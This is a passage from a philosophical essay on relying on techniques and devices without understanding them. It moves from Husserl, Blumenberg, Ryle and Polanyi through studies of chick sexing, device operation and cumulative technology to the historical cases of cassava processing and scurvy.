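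Husserl did not intend reactivation to correct science. *Science and the Lebenswelt* confirms that he kept to his earlier division of labour on this point. Even if everyone reactivated everything, engineers would go on using the same formulas and making the same predictions.

### The argument in premises

We can now set out Husserl's argument:

1. Scientists get many of their results by applying rules to signs, without thinking about what the signs stand for or why the rules are valid.
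2. The signs get their meaning, and the rules their validity, from earlier acts of measuring, idealizing and reasoning, which nobody has to repeat in order to apply the rules.
3. So a person who has only learnt to apply the rules cannot state what the results mean or why they hold.
4. A science is knowledge in the full sense only if those who practise it can state both.
5. Therefore, to the extent that scientists only apply rules, what they have is a technique and not knowledge in the full sense.

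He adds that scientists, or philosophers on their behalf, can and should recover what is missing by reactivation.

This argument does not imply that relying on a technique is unreasonable. That conclusion would also require the premise that only understanding gives grounds for expecting success, which would be hard to reconcile with Husserl's description of the machine as reliable.

### Whitehead on doing without thought

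A quarter-century before the *Crisis*, the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1911) defended mechanical calculation in *An Introduction to Mathematics*. He attacked the common maxim that people should make a habit of thinking about what they are doing. He wrote that civilization advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which need fresh horses and which a commander should save for decisive moments.

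Whitehead's evidence was mathematical notation. He remarked that almost nothing in the modern world would have astonished a Greek mathematician more than learning that compulsory schooling had enabled the whole population of western Europe to divide very large numbers. A good notation relieves the mind of unnecessary work and frees it for harder problems. Woelert makes a similar point against Husserl, and adds that a science that constantly questioned its methods and concepts would make no progress.

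Much of this Husserl could simply accept, having himself admired how a child who has learnt to calculate can outdo the mathematicians of antiquity. His best answer starts from Whitehead's own comparison, because a cavalry commander has to recognise the decisive moment when it comes. For example, pupils learn that they may multiply square roots by multiplying the numbers under the root signs:

√a × √b = √(ab)

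The rule √a × √b = √(ab) always works for positive numbers, so people can apply it to them without thinking. But if a and b are both −1, the rule gives √1, which is 1, while the square root of −1 multiplied by itself is −1. Someone who knows why the rule works for positive numbers has some chance of noticing when it no longer applies.

Whitehead could reply that if a textbook prints "for positive a and b" beside the rule, pupils can follow both the rule and the restriction without understanding either. This is a good reply as far as pupils are concerned, but somebody had to understand the rule to know which restriction to print. Whitehead would hardly have denied this, since in the same book he complained that students struggle with a mass of technical detail because nobody has explained the fundamental ideas to them. He and Husserl disagree more about how many people need to understand mathematics,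 and how often, than about mathematics itself.

### Blumenberg's doorbell

In his essay "Life-World and Technization" (1963), the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg made the more radical objection that leaving out insight is the whole point of a method.

Blumenberg compared two kinds of doorbell. With the old kind, the visitor pulls a handle or turns a key, and his own movement makes the bell ring. With an electric bell, he presses a button, which triggers the sound but doesn't produce it. Nothing about the button suggests a bell, since the same press could also switch on a lamp or start a motor. The effect seems to lie ready behind the button, while a casing hides what produces it.

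Blumenberg thought that formal methods work in the same way. Science is an endless task, but each scientist has only one short life. If every generation had to gain every insight afresh, science could go no further than what one person can think through in a lifetime. A method lets people use a result without the insight that produced it. Blumenberg held that formalizing a procedure in this sense already mechanizes it in principle, even if nobody has built the machine. What Husserl mourned as a loss of meaning was therefore, for Blumenberg, a sacrifice that scientists had imposed on themselves to pursue the aims of science.

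Husserl's best answer is that sacrificing insight differs from forgetting it. He had allowed people to leave it out so long as they know they are doing so. The doorbell shows why this matters. If the wire of an old bell has snapped, the visitor can feel that the handle is slack. An electric button feels the same whether or not the circuit is broken, so a visitor who hears nothing through a thick door can't tell whether the bell is broken or nobody is home. If he remembers that the button depends on a mechanism, he will think of knocking.

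This answer supports a weaker claim than Husserl wanted. To think of knocking, the visitor needs to know only that doorbells sometimes fail. He doesn't need insight into electricity, let alone into the origins of physics, and a lamp that lights up when the bell rings would help him even more. Blumenberg seems to have the stronger argument about what users need in order to rely on a device. But he has not shown that scientists can also do without insight, because someone still has to find out why the bell stopped working.

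An algebraist working on paper sees each sign she moves. Woelert observes that computer operators don't see even this, and that most of them need no firm grasp of the formulas involved. He concludes that the risk of technization grows as computers become more powerful and easier to use. Blumenberg, by contrast, would presumably have described the same development as the method working as intended.

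Blumenberg also attacked the foundation to which Husserl wanted to return, the life-world, which is the world of ordinary perception that everyone takes for granted before any science. Woelert reports his objection that a life-world of pure experience, free of technology, is itself the product of a method, since Husserl reached it by abstracting from how people actually live. People take doorbells for granted as much as they do trees. Husserl can reply that he did not need a world without devices. Later in the *Crisis* he points out that Einstein, when he used Michelson's experiments on light, had to take the apparatus and its scales as things that people could see and read. Instruments can belong to the life-world without weakening that argument.

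### Symbols that help to make the idea

Woelert mainly criticizes the second premise. Husserl tended to write as though people first form an idea by thinking and then attach signs that may later hide it. Woelert argues that some ideas could not have arisen without the signs. His chief example is the coordinate system, which locates each point by numbers so that an equation can describe a curve. He holds that this invention first allowed people to think of the whole of idealized space as a mathematical object, and that pure thought inside one person's head could never have achieved this.

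The formula for (a + b)² shows how this can happen. The formula for (a + b)³ also has a picture, a cube cut into eight blocks. The next one is

(a + b)⁴ = a⁴ + 4a³b + 6a²b² + 4ab³ + b⁴

A fourth power corresponds to no solid body, because space has only three dimensions. Anyone who traces the formula back to a surveyor's field will find only the square and the cube. Mathematicians came to think about four-dimensional figures largely because the algebra still worked for figures they could not picture. It makes little sense here to say that the symbols conceal an idea people had before.

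Husserl could answer that where an idea comes from is a separate question from whether a given person understands it. A pupil who copies the numbers 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 from a table does not know why the 6 is there. To find out, she can write (a + b)⁴ as four brackets multiplied together. Each term of the product contains either a or b from each bracket. Once she sees that there are six ways to take a from two brackets and b from the other two, she has insight in Husserl's sense.

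The answer preserves the distinction between insight and blind operation, but it undermines part of Husserl's historical account. The pupil gained her insight by thinking harder about the symbols, without going back to measurement. Woelert is right that Husserl overstated how far the meaning of advanced mathematics comes from experiences that predate the notation. The second premise therefore needs weakening. People can apply rules without knowing what makes the rules valid, but that validity may come from facts about the symbolism itself.

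### Nobody can reactivate everything

In "The Origin of Geometry", Husserl raised a practical objection to his own view. A modern theorem may depend on a thousand earlier results. If a mathematician needed half a day to think through each one, she would spend two working years on them before she could use the theorem. Husserl admitted that a science like modern geometry would be impossible if geometers had to run through the whole chain of grounds every time.

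Husserl's answer relied on deduction. If someone can reactivate the axioms, and each later step follows evidently from the ones before, then the consequences inherit the evidence of the axioms. She need not go back to the beginning every time, as long as she could. Husserl conceded that no person or community has an unlimited capacity to do this. He treated such a capacity as an idealization, like a perfectly straight line.

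The claim now depends heavily on the word "could". Weber made a similar claim about the tram passenger, who could find out how the tram works if he wished. A mathematician could check any one of the thousand results, but in practice she relies on her memory for those she has checked and on colleagues for the rest. Deduction passes on the truth of the axioms only if nobody made a mistake, and she cannot confirm that for herself without doing the two years' work. The objection therefore shows that hardly any individual has full knowledge of a modern science, but it does not refute the fourth premise, which states what such knowledge would be.

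Husserl's most defensible position is therefore that a scientific community should keep its methods open to reactivation, so that someone understands each part and the others can learn it when doubts arise. This demand falls more on universities and laboratories than on individuals, and they can meet it even if most of their members calculate without understanding the methods most of the time.

### Justification, meaning or responsibility

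Husserl's criticism is mainly about meaning. The pupil who crosses out −2 does not know what he has crossed out, and in Husserl's view the physicist who denies that tomatoes are red has misread his own equations. But both can have excellent grounds for relying on the numbers they get.

Husserl's comparison is also about responsibility, but mainly the responsibility of scientists and philosophers. Toonen, in *The 'Siloization' of Sciences*, argues on Husserl's behalf that only a rigorous and self-responsible philosophy can end the crisis. Husserl demanded that people who speak with the authority of science be able to answer for what they assert. It would be strange to demand the same of someone who only uses a device, such as a visitor ringing a doorbell.

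Husserl's charge is relevant to justification only when a person without insight into a method applies it beyond the cases for which it holds, as happened with the square roots of −1.

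## How operating a machine differs from exercising a skill

Husserl compared scientists with artists, who work well but can seldom state their principles, and later with people who operate a machine they do not understand. Artists and joiners have a practical skill, a trained ability to do something well, while someone who presses a button may need hardly any skill. So a person who relies on a joiner with no theory of joinery need not be as willing to rely on a machine that nobody can explain.

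### Aristotle on experience and art

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished experience, which is knowing that something works, from art, by which he meant a craft or science whose master also knows why it works. A healer draws on experience to judge that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and several others when they had a certain disease. The healer needs art to judge that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that disease.

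Aristotle observed that people with experience succeed more often than those who have theory without experience, because a physician treats a particular patient, such as Callias, and not man in general. Someone who knows only the general truth may fail to recognise the case in front of him. Aristotle still considered the master craftsman, who knows why his methods work, wiser than people with experience alone, and thought one sign of this was that he can teach.

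Aristotle also compared manual workers to fire, which burns without knowing what it does, although he added that the workers act from habit. His own example of the healer counts against this comparison, because the healer, unlike fire, has to recognise that Callias has the same disease the remedy helped before.

### Whether a skilled person applies a theory

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that skill in general cannot work by silently applying a theory, though the healer may be doing so. He rejected the view that people act intelligently only when they first consider a rule and then follow it. Considering a rule can itself be done well or badly, so it too would require an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule. Nobody could ever begin, which Ryle compared to trying to borrow money when nobody has any.

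In one of Ryle's examples, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position. In another, which Ryle took from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More statements will not help him, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference.

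Ryle held that people show they know how to reason by drawing valid inferences and by detecting and correcting fallacies, even if they have never heard of formal logic. He allowed that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but the skilled person need not be able to give that explanation.

In *Knowing how*, Williamson and Stanley (2001) replied to Ryle that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. Ryle's regress starts only if people must contemplate a fact each time they use their knowledge of it. But someone turning a doorknob can use her knowledge that this will open the door without saying so to herself. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is a way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride, and she thinks of it in a practical manner. They need the last condition because a person who has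 never ridden could point at a cyclist and truly say, "That is a way for me to ride."

A contribution to the Minds Online philosophy conference reports the objection that this practical way of thinking is obscure at best. The objection is fair, since the condition seems to name what Ryle thought a list of facts leaves out. But the doorknob example does show that people can use what they know without first reciting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that by "knowledge-that" Ryle meant considering rules or recipes to guide one's actions, so his target was narrower than the view Williamson and Stanley defend.

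The dispute matters less for reliance than it may seem. Whichever side is right, Hannah can ride without knowing any physics, and she could not have learned to ride just by memorising a manual.

Williamson and Stanley also deny that every ability is know-how. For example, Hannah digests food, but she doesn't know how to digest it. Similarly, a lift passenger knows how to choose a floor, but the lift hoists her without any know-how on her part.

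### The rule that cyclists cannot state

The best-known example of a skill that people can't put into words comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side has to steer towards that side. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule that the radius r of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed v divided by the angle of lean a:

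r ∝ v²/a

A cyclist leaning 5 degrees at 5 metres per second has to follow a curve with a radius of about 29 metres to keep the lean constant. At twice the speed, the radius has to be four times as large, about 117 metres. A slightly tighter turn brings the cyclist upright.

Polanyi noted that a cyclist may not know how she keeps her balance, or may be entirely wrong about it, and still ride well. He called such knowledge tacit. Telling a beginner the rule for how sharply to turn would not help her, because she would fall before she could work out the radius. He concluded that the rule is useless to a rider "unless known tacitly".

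That last phrase suggests that the cyclist knows the rule in some hidden way, but the example does not show this. A falling stone also conforms to d = 4.9t² without knowing the formula.

Polanyi's rule also covers only part of what cyclists do. According to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, the force that a steady curve produces is too weak to balance the rider at very low speeds. At 1 metre per second, the rule would require a curve with a radius of 1.2 metres, less than the length of the bicycle. At such speeds, riders depend on quick turns of the handlebar instead. A cyclist who slows down for a red light therefore changes her method of balancing, probably without knowing it.

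### What chick sexers can and cannot say

Philosophers often mention chick sexers alongside cyclists. Egg producers want to remove male chicks on the first day, before paying to feed them, but day-old males and females look alike to an untrained eye. In the story philosophers usually tell, expert sexers can distinguish them almost perfectly but have no idea how. A caption in a psychology textbook, Macmillan's *Hmm … male or female?*, states that "they just know". The philosopher Robert Brandom passed on a version in which sexers think they are using sight but are actually using smell.

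Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that some chick sexers could describe the difference they looked for. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. A sexer gently opens the chick's vent with thumbs and forefinger and looks for about half a second at a swelling the size of a pinhead, which is rounded in males and pointed or flat in females. The sexers called it "the bead", and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Experts can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy.

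The researchers then tested how much of the skill a novice could learn from a description of the bead. They showed 18 photographs to students and university staff who had never sexed a chick. One group got 60.5 percent right, spent about a minute reading where to look and what shape to look for, and then got 84 percent. Another group took the test twice without instructions and didn't improve. Five professionals got 72 percent on the same photographs.

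The experiment shows that people can describe much of what sexers look for. It also counts heavily against the story about smell, because the photographs carried no scent. It does not show that anyone can replace a professional after a minute's reading. Most of the photographs showed unusual types, and the professionals could not handle the chicks as they do at work, where they vary the pressure on a doubtful bead to see its shape better.

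The usual story that chicken sexers can't explain their skill is partly true. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that sexers often say they don't know how they decide, and quotes one who recalled, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that when the shape of the genital bead is unclear, sexers match the chick to types they have learnt. Horsey writes that teachers point out the cues, but none of the sexers Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed remembered being shown simple diagrams. They had learnt by sorting live birds and having experts check the results.

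A chick sexer who can describe the bead knows what to look for, but may not know why males have rounder ones. If she doesn't, she has experience in Aristotle's sense but not art, yet she can still teach a beginner a good deal. The ability to teach is therefore weaker evidence of knowing why than Aristotle thought.

### Five points of comparison

Riding a bicycle is a skill that involves a machine, so the involvement of a machine can't alone distinguish operating a machine from exercising a skill. Operating a machine can also become a skill. Polanyi describes someone who learns a driving manual by heart, practises at the wheel, and eventually drives without thinking about the text.

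We can compare the cyclist, the sexer and a lift passenger with two people whose work combines skill and operation. A bank clerk divides 72 by the yearly interest rate to tell customers how many years their savings will take to double, without knowing why the method works. A doctor reads a computer's estimate of each patient's chance of a heart attack within ten years.

| | Where the competence lies | Feedback | Adjustment mid-course | Repair of a failure | New conditions |
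|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | In her trained body | Immediate and constant | Steers all the time | Recovers from a wobble | Most bicycles |
| Chick sexer | In her eyes and hands | Experts' checks and opened birds | Changes the pressure, asks a colleague | Relearns a cue | Other flocks, but rare types take years |
| Lift passenger | In the lift and those who maintain it | Sees which floor she reaches | Can choose another floor | Calls for help | Any lift with familiar controls |
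| Clerk with a formula | In the formula, apart from the arithmetic | Almost none | Can redo the sum | Cannot correct the formula | Only rates for which the formula holds |
| Doctor with a risk score | Partly in her training, partly in the score | Slow and hard to interpret | Can consider what the score omits | Can set the score aside | Patients like those behind the score |

We can see where the competence lies by putting a beginner in each person's place. A beginner soon falls off the bicycle but reaches the fourth floor as reliably as someone who has used the lift for thirty years. Anyone who can divide gets the same answer as the clerk. A beginner could also read the doctor's score, but would be worse at judging whether it suits a particular patient, an ability Aristotle attributed to experienced physicians.

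Feedback reaches the cyclist almost at once. The University of Cambridge explains that a rider who starts to fall to the right steers slightly to the right, which moves the wheels back underneath her, and then steers back onto her path. A chick sexer's feedback comes from other people, and her mistakes can cost her money. Biederman and Shiffrar report that one hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers 1 cent for each bird they got right and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. For 1,000 birds, a sexer earned $6.40 at 99 percent accuracy and $2.80 at 98 percent, but lost 80 cents at 97 percent.

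The clerk and the doctor learn much less from their results. At 6 percent interest, the clerk's rule gives 12 years for money to double, close to the true 11.9, but few customers will come back after 12 years to tell her whether it was right. If the doctor's score gives a patient an 8 percent risk and he then has a heart attack, the score may still have been right. To check it, she would have to follow hundreds of similar patients for ten years and see whether about 8 in every 100 had one.

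The doctor can adjust her judgement when she knows something the score leaves out. Suppose she learns that the patient's father and brother both died young of heart disease. She may reasonably raise her estimate, but if the score already includes family history, she will count it twice. To adjust sensibly, she needs to know which facts went into the score, but not how the computer combined them.

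The clerk's lack of understanding is most serious when she needs to correct a mistake. At 72 percent interest, her rule gives a doubling time of one year. But after one year 100 pounds has become only 172, and the savings take about 15 months to double. Someone who understands compound interest can see this and work out the right answer, whereas the clerk may repeat the division, get 1 again and feel reassured. By Ryle's standard, she knows how to divide but not how to estimate the growth of savings, because she can correct mistakes only in the division.

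Skills can carry over surprisingly well to new conditions. In *The stability of the bicycle*, published in Physics Today, the chemist David Jones describes trying to build an unridable bicycle. He added a second front wheel that spun backwards and cancelled the stabilising effect of the first, but he could still ride the bicycle easily.

A skill can fail after what looks like a small change. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* describes how Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist, tried a bicycle whose front wheel turned the opposite way from the handlebar. He needed eight months of daily practice to learn to ride it. By then he could no longer ride an ordinary bicycle, though he relearnt that in 15 minutes.

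The lift passenger, by contrast, can use lifts in a hundred cities without practice, because their designers have kept the controls much the same. So a skill doesn't always transfer to more situations than the ability to operate a machine. For reliance, it matters more whether a person can tell when she has gone beyond the range in which her method works. Sandlin could tell as soon as he tried to ride, but the clerk gets a plausible number at any rate of interest.

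### Whether skilled people are just as opaque

Someone may object that people rely on opaque experts all the time, so opacity in a machine raises no new problem. Horsey gives this objection considerable support. He argues that expert chick sexers use the same process everyone uses to recognise a chair or a tiger, and that nobody can observe this process in themselves.

People can even be wrong about how they exercise a skill. When researchers asked readers whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", the readers often said yes, apparently because it sounds like "rose". They seem to have been turning letters into sounds without realising it, though most readers think they recognise whole words at a glance.

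Suppose a hatchery owner has to choose between an expert chick sexer and a sorting machine, and nobody can tell him exactly how either one gets its results. He lacks the competence himself in either case, so it makes no difference to him where it lies. He can also check both in the same way, by having someone open a sample of the birds and count the mistakes, so the availability of feedback gives him no reason to prefer one over the other.

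He can partly answer the objection by pointing to mid-course adjustment. A chick sexer who is unsure can look again or ask a colleague. The machine can flag a doubtful chick only if its designers built this in, and the owner would still have to find out whether it flags the right ones.

He can give a better answer by pointing to how faults are repaired. If the chick sexer starts making mistakes, an experienced colleague can watch her work and point out what she is missing, even if neither has a theory of chick anatomy. If nobody understands how the machine works, its owner may have to replace it or, if it learns from examples, pay someone to retrain it and hope the fault disappears.

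The two also differ in how well they carry over to new conditions, because people tend to find the same things difficult. After a minute of instruction, Biederman and Shiffrar's novices found largely the same photographs hard as the professionals did, and the correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82. An owner who has learnt to look for the bead can therefore guess which chicks might mislead his sexer. He can't do this for a machine, which may fail in ways he would never think of, like the image classifier that used snow as a sign of wolves.

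But this advantage comes from familiarity, and the owner can also learn where the machine goes wrong if he tests it enough. If he has checked its work on 100,000 chicks of the breed he keeps and found few errors, he has more reason to rely on it than on a trainee in her second month, who is probably still less than 95 percent accurate. If he switches to another breed, he should test the machine again.

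## How well people use what they do not understand

Psychologists have tried to measure how much it harms people like the hatchery owner not to know how their machines work, and historians have traced the effects over centuries. Such ignorance does little harm in some tasks and a great deal in others.

### A control panel with and without its diagram

Almost everybody can use a telephone without knowing how the network works, yet it seems obvious that knowing how a device works should help people operate it. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested this by having 40 volunteers learn to make one of the lights flash on a panel of switches, buttons and lights.

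Half of them learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and description of the parts behind the panel, which the researchers presented as the controls of a "phaser bank", a weapon in the television series *Star Trek*. Power flowed from a switch through a booster to two accumulators, and a selector set which accumulator fired the phasers when the operator pressed a button. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for faults.

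People who studied the diagram took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, while the rote learners took 270. Most of the difference came from a few procedures. When one accumulator had failed and the operator had to switch to the other, the rote learners took two to three times as long to learn the procedure. After a week, the diagram group used a correct procedure in 79 percent of trials and the rote group in 71 percent.

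The diagram made a bigger difference to efficiency. Kieras and Bovair had put useless steps into some of the procedures. For example, if the booster had failed, its light stayed off when the operator turned on the power, so there was no point in selecting an accumulator and pressing the button. A week after training, the diagram group skipped such steps in 48 percent of the trials where they could, while the rote group did so in 16 percent.

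But people took 1,141 seconds on average to learn the diagram, which saved them only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. At that rate, they would have had to learn about fifteen procedures to make up the time spent on the diagram. Someone who needs just two or three would finish sooner by learning them by rote.

The diagram group was also more likely to decide that the device was dead without pressing the button to check, a mistake that made up 28 percent of their errors and 5 percent of the rote group's. When the phasers had failed, most people in both groups tried the second accumulator. A light showed that the first one was working, so anyone who reasoned from the diagram could have seen that the fault lay further along. The diagram group did no better here than the rote group, so having the relevant knowledge did not ensure that they used it.

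In a second experiment, ten new volunteers had to work out the procedures for themselves. The first time they met the faults, those without the diagram moved the controls about 23 times per fault, and those with it about 9 times. More than half of the button presses by the group without the diagram made no sense given how the device worked, such as pressing the button for one accumulator with the selector set to the other. But by its third round, this group needed about 8 movements per fault, as few as the diagram group had needed in its second round.

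Trial and error could replace understanding here because the light showed within seconds whether an attempt had worked, and a wrong attempt did no harm. At the controls of a chemical plant, making the first 23 movements by trial and error might be too dangerous.

Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then tested which part of the description had helped. He told some people only how the controls connected to the parts, and gave others only the invented physics of phasers. People who knew the connections needed 6.3 control movements on average, whether or not they also had the *Star Trek* story. Those who had read only the physics needed 17.7, and those who had read neither needed 24.3, but the difference between these last two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

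Knowing which switch sent power where helped people because they could use it to work out what would happen if a part failed. They could not work this out from the physics, although it sounded deeper. The result may not hold for every device, since power in this panel was either on or off. Someone who runs a boiler may need a general principle, such as that pressure rises with temperature, to predict what changing the setting will do.

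### Improving a wheel without understanding it

These volunteers only had to operate a finished device. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues ran an experiment on students in Lille that challenged the assumption that improving a device takes more understanding than operating one. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes the experiment. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The students worked in chains of five, and each one saw the previous student's last two designs and their results.

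Two things determine how fast such a wheel rolls. It is easier to spin if its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the slope. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

In the 14 chains that passed on only designs, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to about 146 in the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so after four handovers the chains had made more than 70 percent of the possible gain. The students' average score on the ten questions was 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

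In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Only 6 of the 56 people who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Another 32 received a theory about one factor, and they understood that factor better, but the other one worse, than people who had received no theory. A student who has read that the weights should be near the axle will tend to build compact, balanced wheels, and so never see how an unbalanced one performs.

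François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the students had learned more than the test showed. It let them answer "no difference", which was always wrong. A student who assumed that all three answers were equally common might choose it about a third of the time and lose those points. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues repeated the experiment with a longer test that left this answer out. This time, understanding rose along with speed. They concluded that people improve technology partly through technical reasoning. By this they mean reasoning about physical properties, which people can often do without putting it into words. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), understanding rose again, even though people received only partial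 or degraded information from their predecessors.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran the experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg, and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). People's scores on the paired wheels were unrelated to the speed of their own wheels. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argued that the original test was flawed because it trained people to build wheels and then tested whether they could compare them.

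This criticism is only partly convincing. If understanding means being able to say how a result would change under other conditions, predicting which of two unfamiliar wheels will be faster is a good test of it. The students in Gothenburg had evidently learned something about the wheel, but many of them could not apply it to wheels they had not built. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes objects more generally that Osiurak and his colleagues never make clear how technical reasoning differs from ordinary reasoning about physical things.

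None of these experiments shows whether understanding caused the improvement, since the two could rise together without one causing the other. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, addressed this in two experiments with 900 people. One group saw the wheel roll. A second group only moved four sliders and saw a payoff, without knowing that a wheel determined it. For a third group, the researchers assigned payoffs to the slider positions at random, so there was no rule to understand.

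Payoffs rose from one generation to the next in all three groups, because people could keep a good setting they had inherited and discard bad ones. But people earned more when there was a pattern to find, about 11 pence more per attempt in the first experiment and 4 pence more in the second. Part of the 11-pence gap came from luck, because many beginners put all the sliders in the same position, which happened to pay well on the wheel. Watching the wheel roll gave no further advantage, which counts against the view that people need a special kind of reasoning about physical objects.

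Understanding therefore seems to speed up improvement without being necessary for it, at least on a task like this one. Passing on designs is also not always the best way to improve them. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), people who kept learning by themselves did better than those in any other condition.

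The wheel is also much simpler than most real tools. For example, a bowstring that makes the arrow fly faster may also make the bow vibrate more and so perform worse overall. Saral and colleagues mention interviews with bowmakers among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. The interviews suggest that even these bowmakers have a limited grasp of how a bow's features affect its efficiency.

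### People who think they understand

People who know that they do not understand a device can be careful with it or ask someone who does. Frank Keil thinks people often do not realize that they lack this understanding, a view that draws on experiments he and Leonid Rozenblit reported in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood things such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock, then to write out, step by step, how each one works and rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower because many people had discovered while writing that they could not explain the device. Rozenblit and Keil called people's initial overestimate of their understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

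The illusion was strong for devices and for natural phenomena such as tides. People judged themselves much more accurately when they had to retell the plot of a film or explain how to do something, such as bake biscuits. So a person may know quite well whether she can operate a device but be wrong about whether she understands how it works. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their understanding most for devices with many visible parts, and suggested that people mistake what they can see for what they know.

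Rebecca Lawson's *The Science of Cycleology* (2006) tested people's understanding of bicycles by asking them where the frame, pedals and chain go, instead of asking them to rate their own understanding. Many made serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels, which would stop the bicycle from steering. Experienced cyclists made fewer mistakes but still made some.

*Broad Effects of Shallow Understanding* (Ethan Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports that after trying to explain a zip, people also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Writing about zips is unlikely to have revealed a gap in their knowledge of snow, so a failed explanation may make people more modest in general, including about things they do understand. This weakens the ratings as a measure of how much people know about a particular device, but it does not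 affect Lawson's result, which did not depend on ratings.

### Cassava and the steps that seem unnecessary

People have used some methods for generations without being able to explain why they work. One example is the preparation of bitter cassava, a root that feeds millions of people in the tropics. It contains linamarin, which releases cyanide when the root's cells break open. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the fibre and starch from the liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them.

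Each of these steps helps cyanide escape or wash away. Henrich argues that a woman working alone could hardly discover that they are needed. If she only boiled the roots, they would lose most of their bitterness and she would not feel ill after eating them. She would save hours of work every day, and any harm from small amounts of cyanide might take years to appear. By then she would have no reason to connect it with the steps she had skipped. Henrich thinks the method survives because people copy it faithfully, including the parts whose purpose they cannot explain.

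Shortening the process has harmed people in central Africa. *Shortcuts in Cassava Processing and Risk of Dietary Cyanide Exposure in Zaire* (Banea, Poulter and Rosling, 1992) describes villages where families had begun to soak the roots for one night instead of about three, so that they could sell more. Some of these villages had outbreaks of konzo, a disease that suddenly and permanently weakens the legs. Researchers attribute konzo to cyanide combined with a diet low in protein, since the body needs sulphur from protein to neutralise the poison. The shorter soak had seemed harmless, and the flour still looked and tasted like food.

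People who prepare cassava can understand why it needs processing. In *The Importance of Being Bitter*, Linley Chiwona-Karltun and colleagues (1998) interviewed women in Malawi who could tell bitter varieties from sweet ones and knew that the bitter roots were dangerous without processing. The women often preferred the bitter varieties because the danger kept thieves away. It is much harder to know what a third night of soaking adds to the second, which is what a family in a hurry needs to know.

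### How the navy lost a cure for scurvy

The families in Zaire left out part of a method without any theory of why that would be safe, whereas people changed a method of preventing scurvy because they had the wrong theory. Scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C, which nobody identified until around 1930. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to twelve sick sailors, two men to each. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. From 1795 the Royal Navy issued lemon juice widely, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780 and two in 1806.

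Nobody in the navy knew why lemon juice prevented scurvy. *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (Carpenter, 1986) explains that many doctors credited the acid. On that theory, it hardly mattered which sour fruit the juice came from or how old it was. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the British West Indies, which are just as sour but whose juice protects much less well against scurvy. Producers also left the juice exposed to air and ran it through copper pipes. Air and copper both destroy vitamin C but leave the acid, so the juice still seemed to be in good condition.

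For some years the change did no obvious harm, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors soon had fresh food again. The juice's weakness became clear when men went without fresh food for long periods. Scurvy crippled George Nares's Arctic expedition of 1875, although it had sailed with plenty of lime juice. An official committee blamed Nares for sending out sledge parties without the juice, so the outbreak did not discredit the theory that lime juice prevented scurvy. Other doctors began to doubt that juice prevented scurvy at all, and some decided that tainted meat caused it. Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition set out in 1901 with a doctor who believed this.

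During the First World War, Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London tested the juices on animals and found fresh lime juice only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice, and preserved lime juice practically useless. Alice Henderson Smith (1919), in *A Historical Inquiry into the Efficacy of Lime-Juice for the Prevention and Cure of Scurvy*, then showed that sailors and officials had used the name "lime juice" for lemon juice as well. This helped to hide the switch from lemons to limes, because someone reading the old reports of success could easily suppose that they were about the juice of limes.

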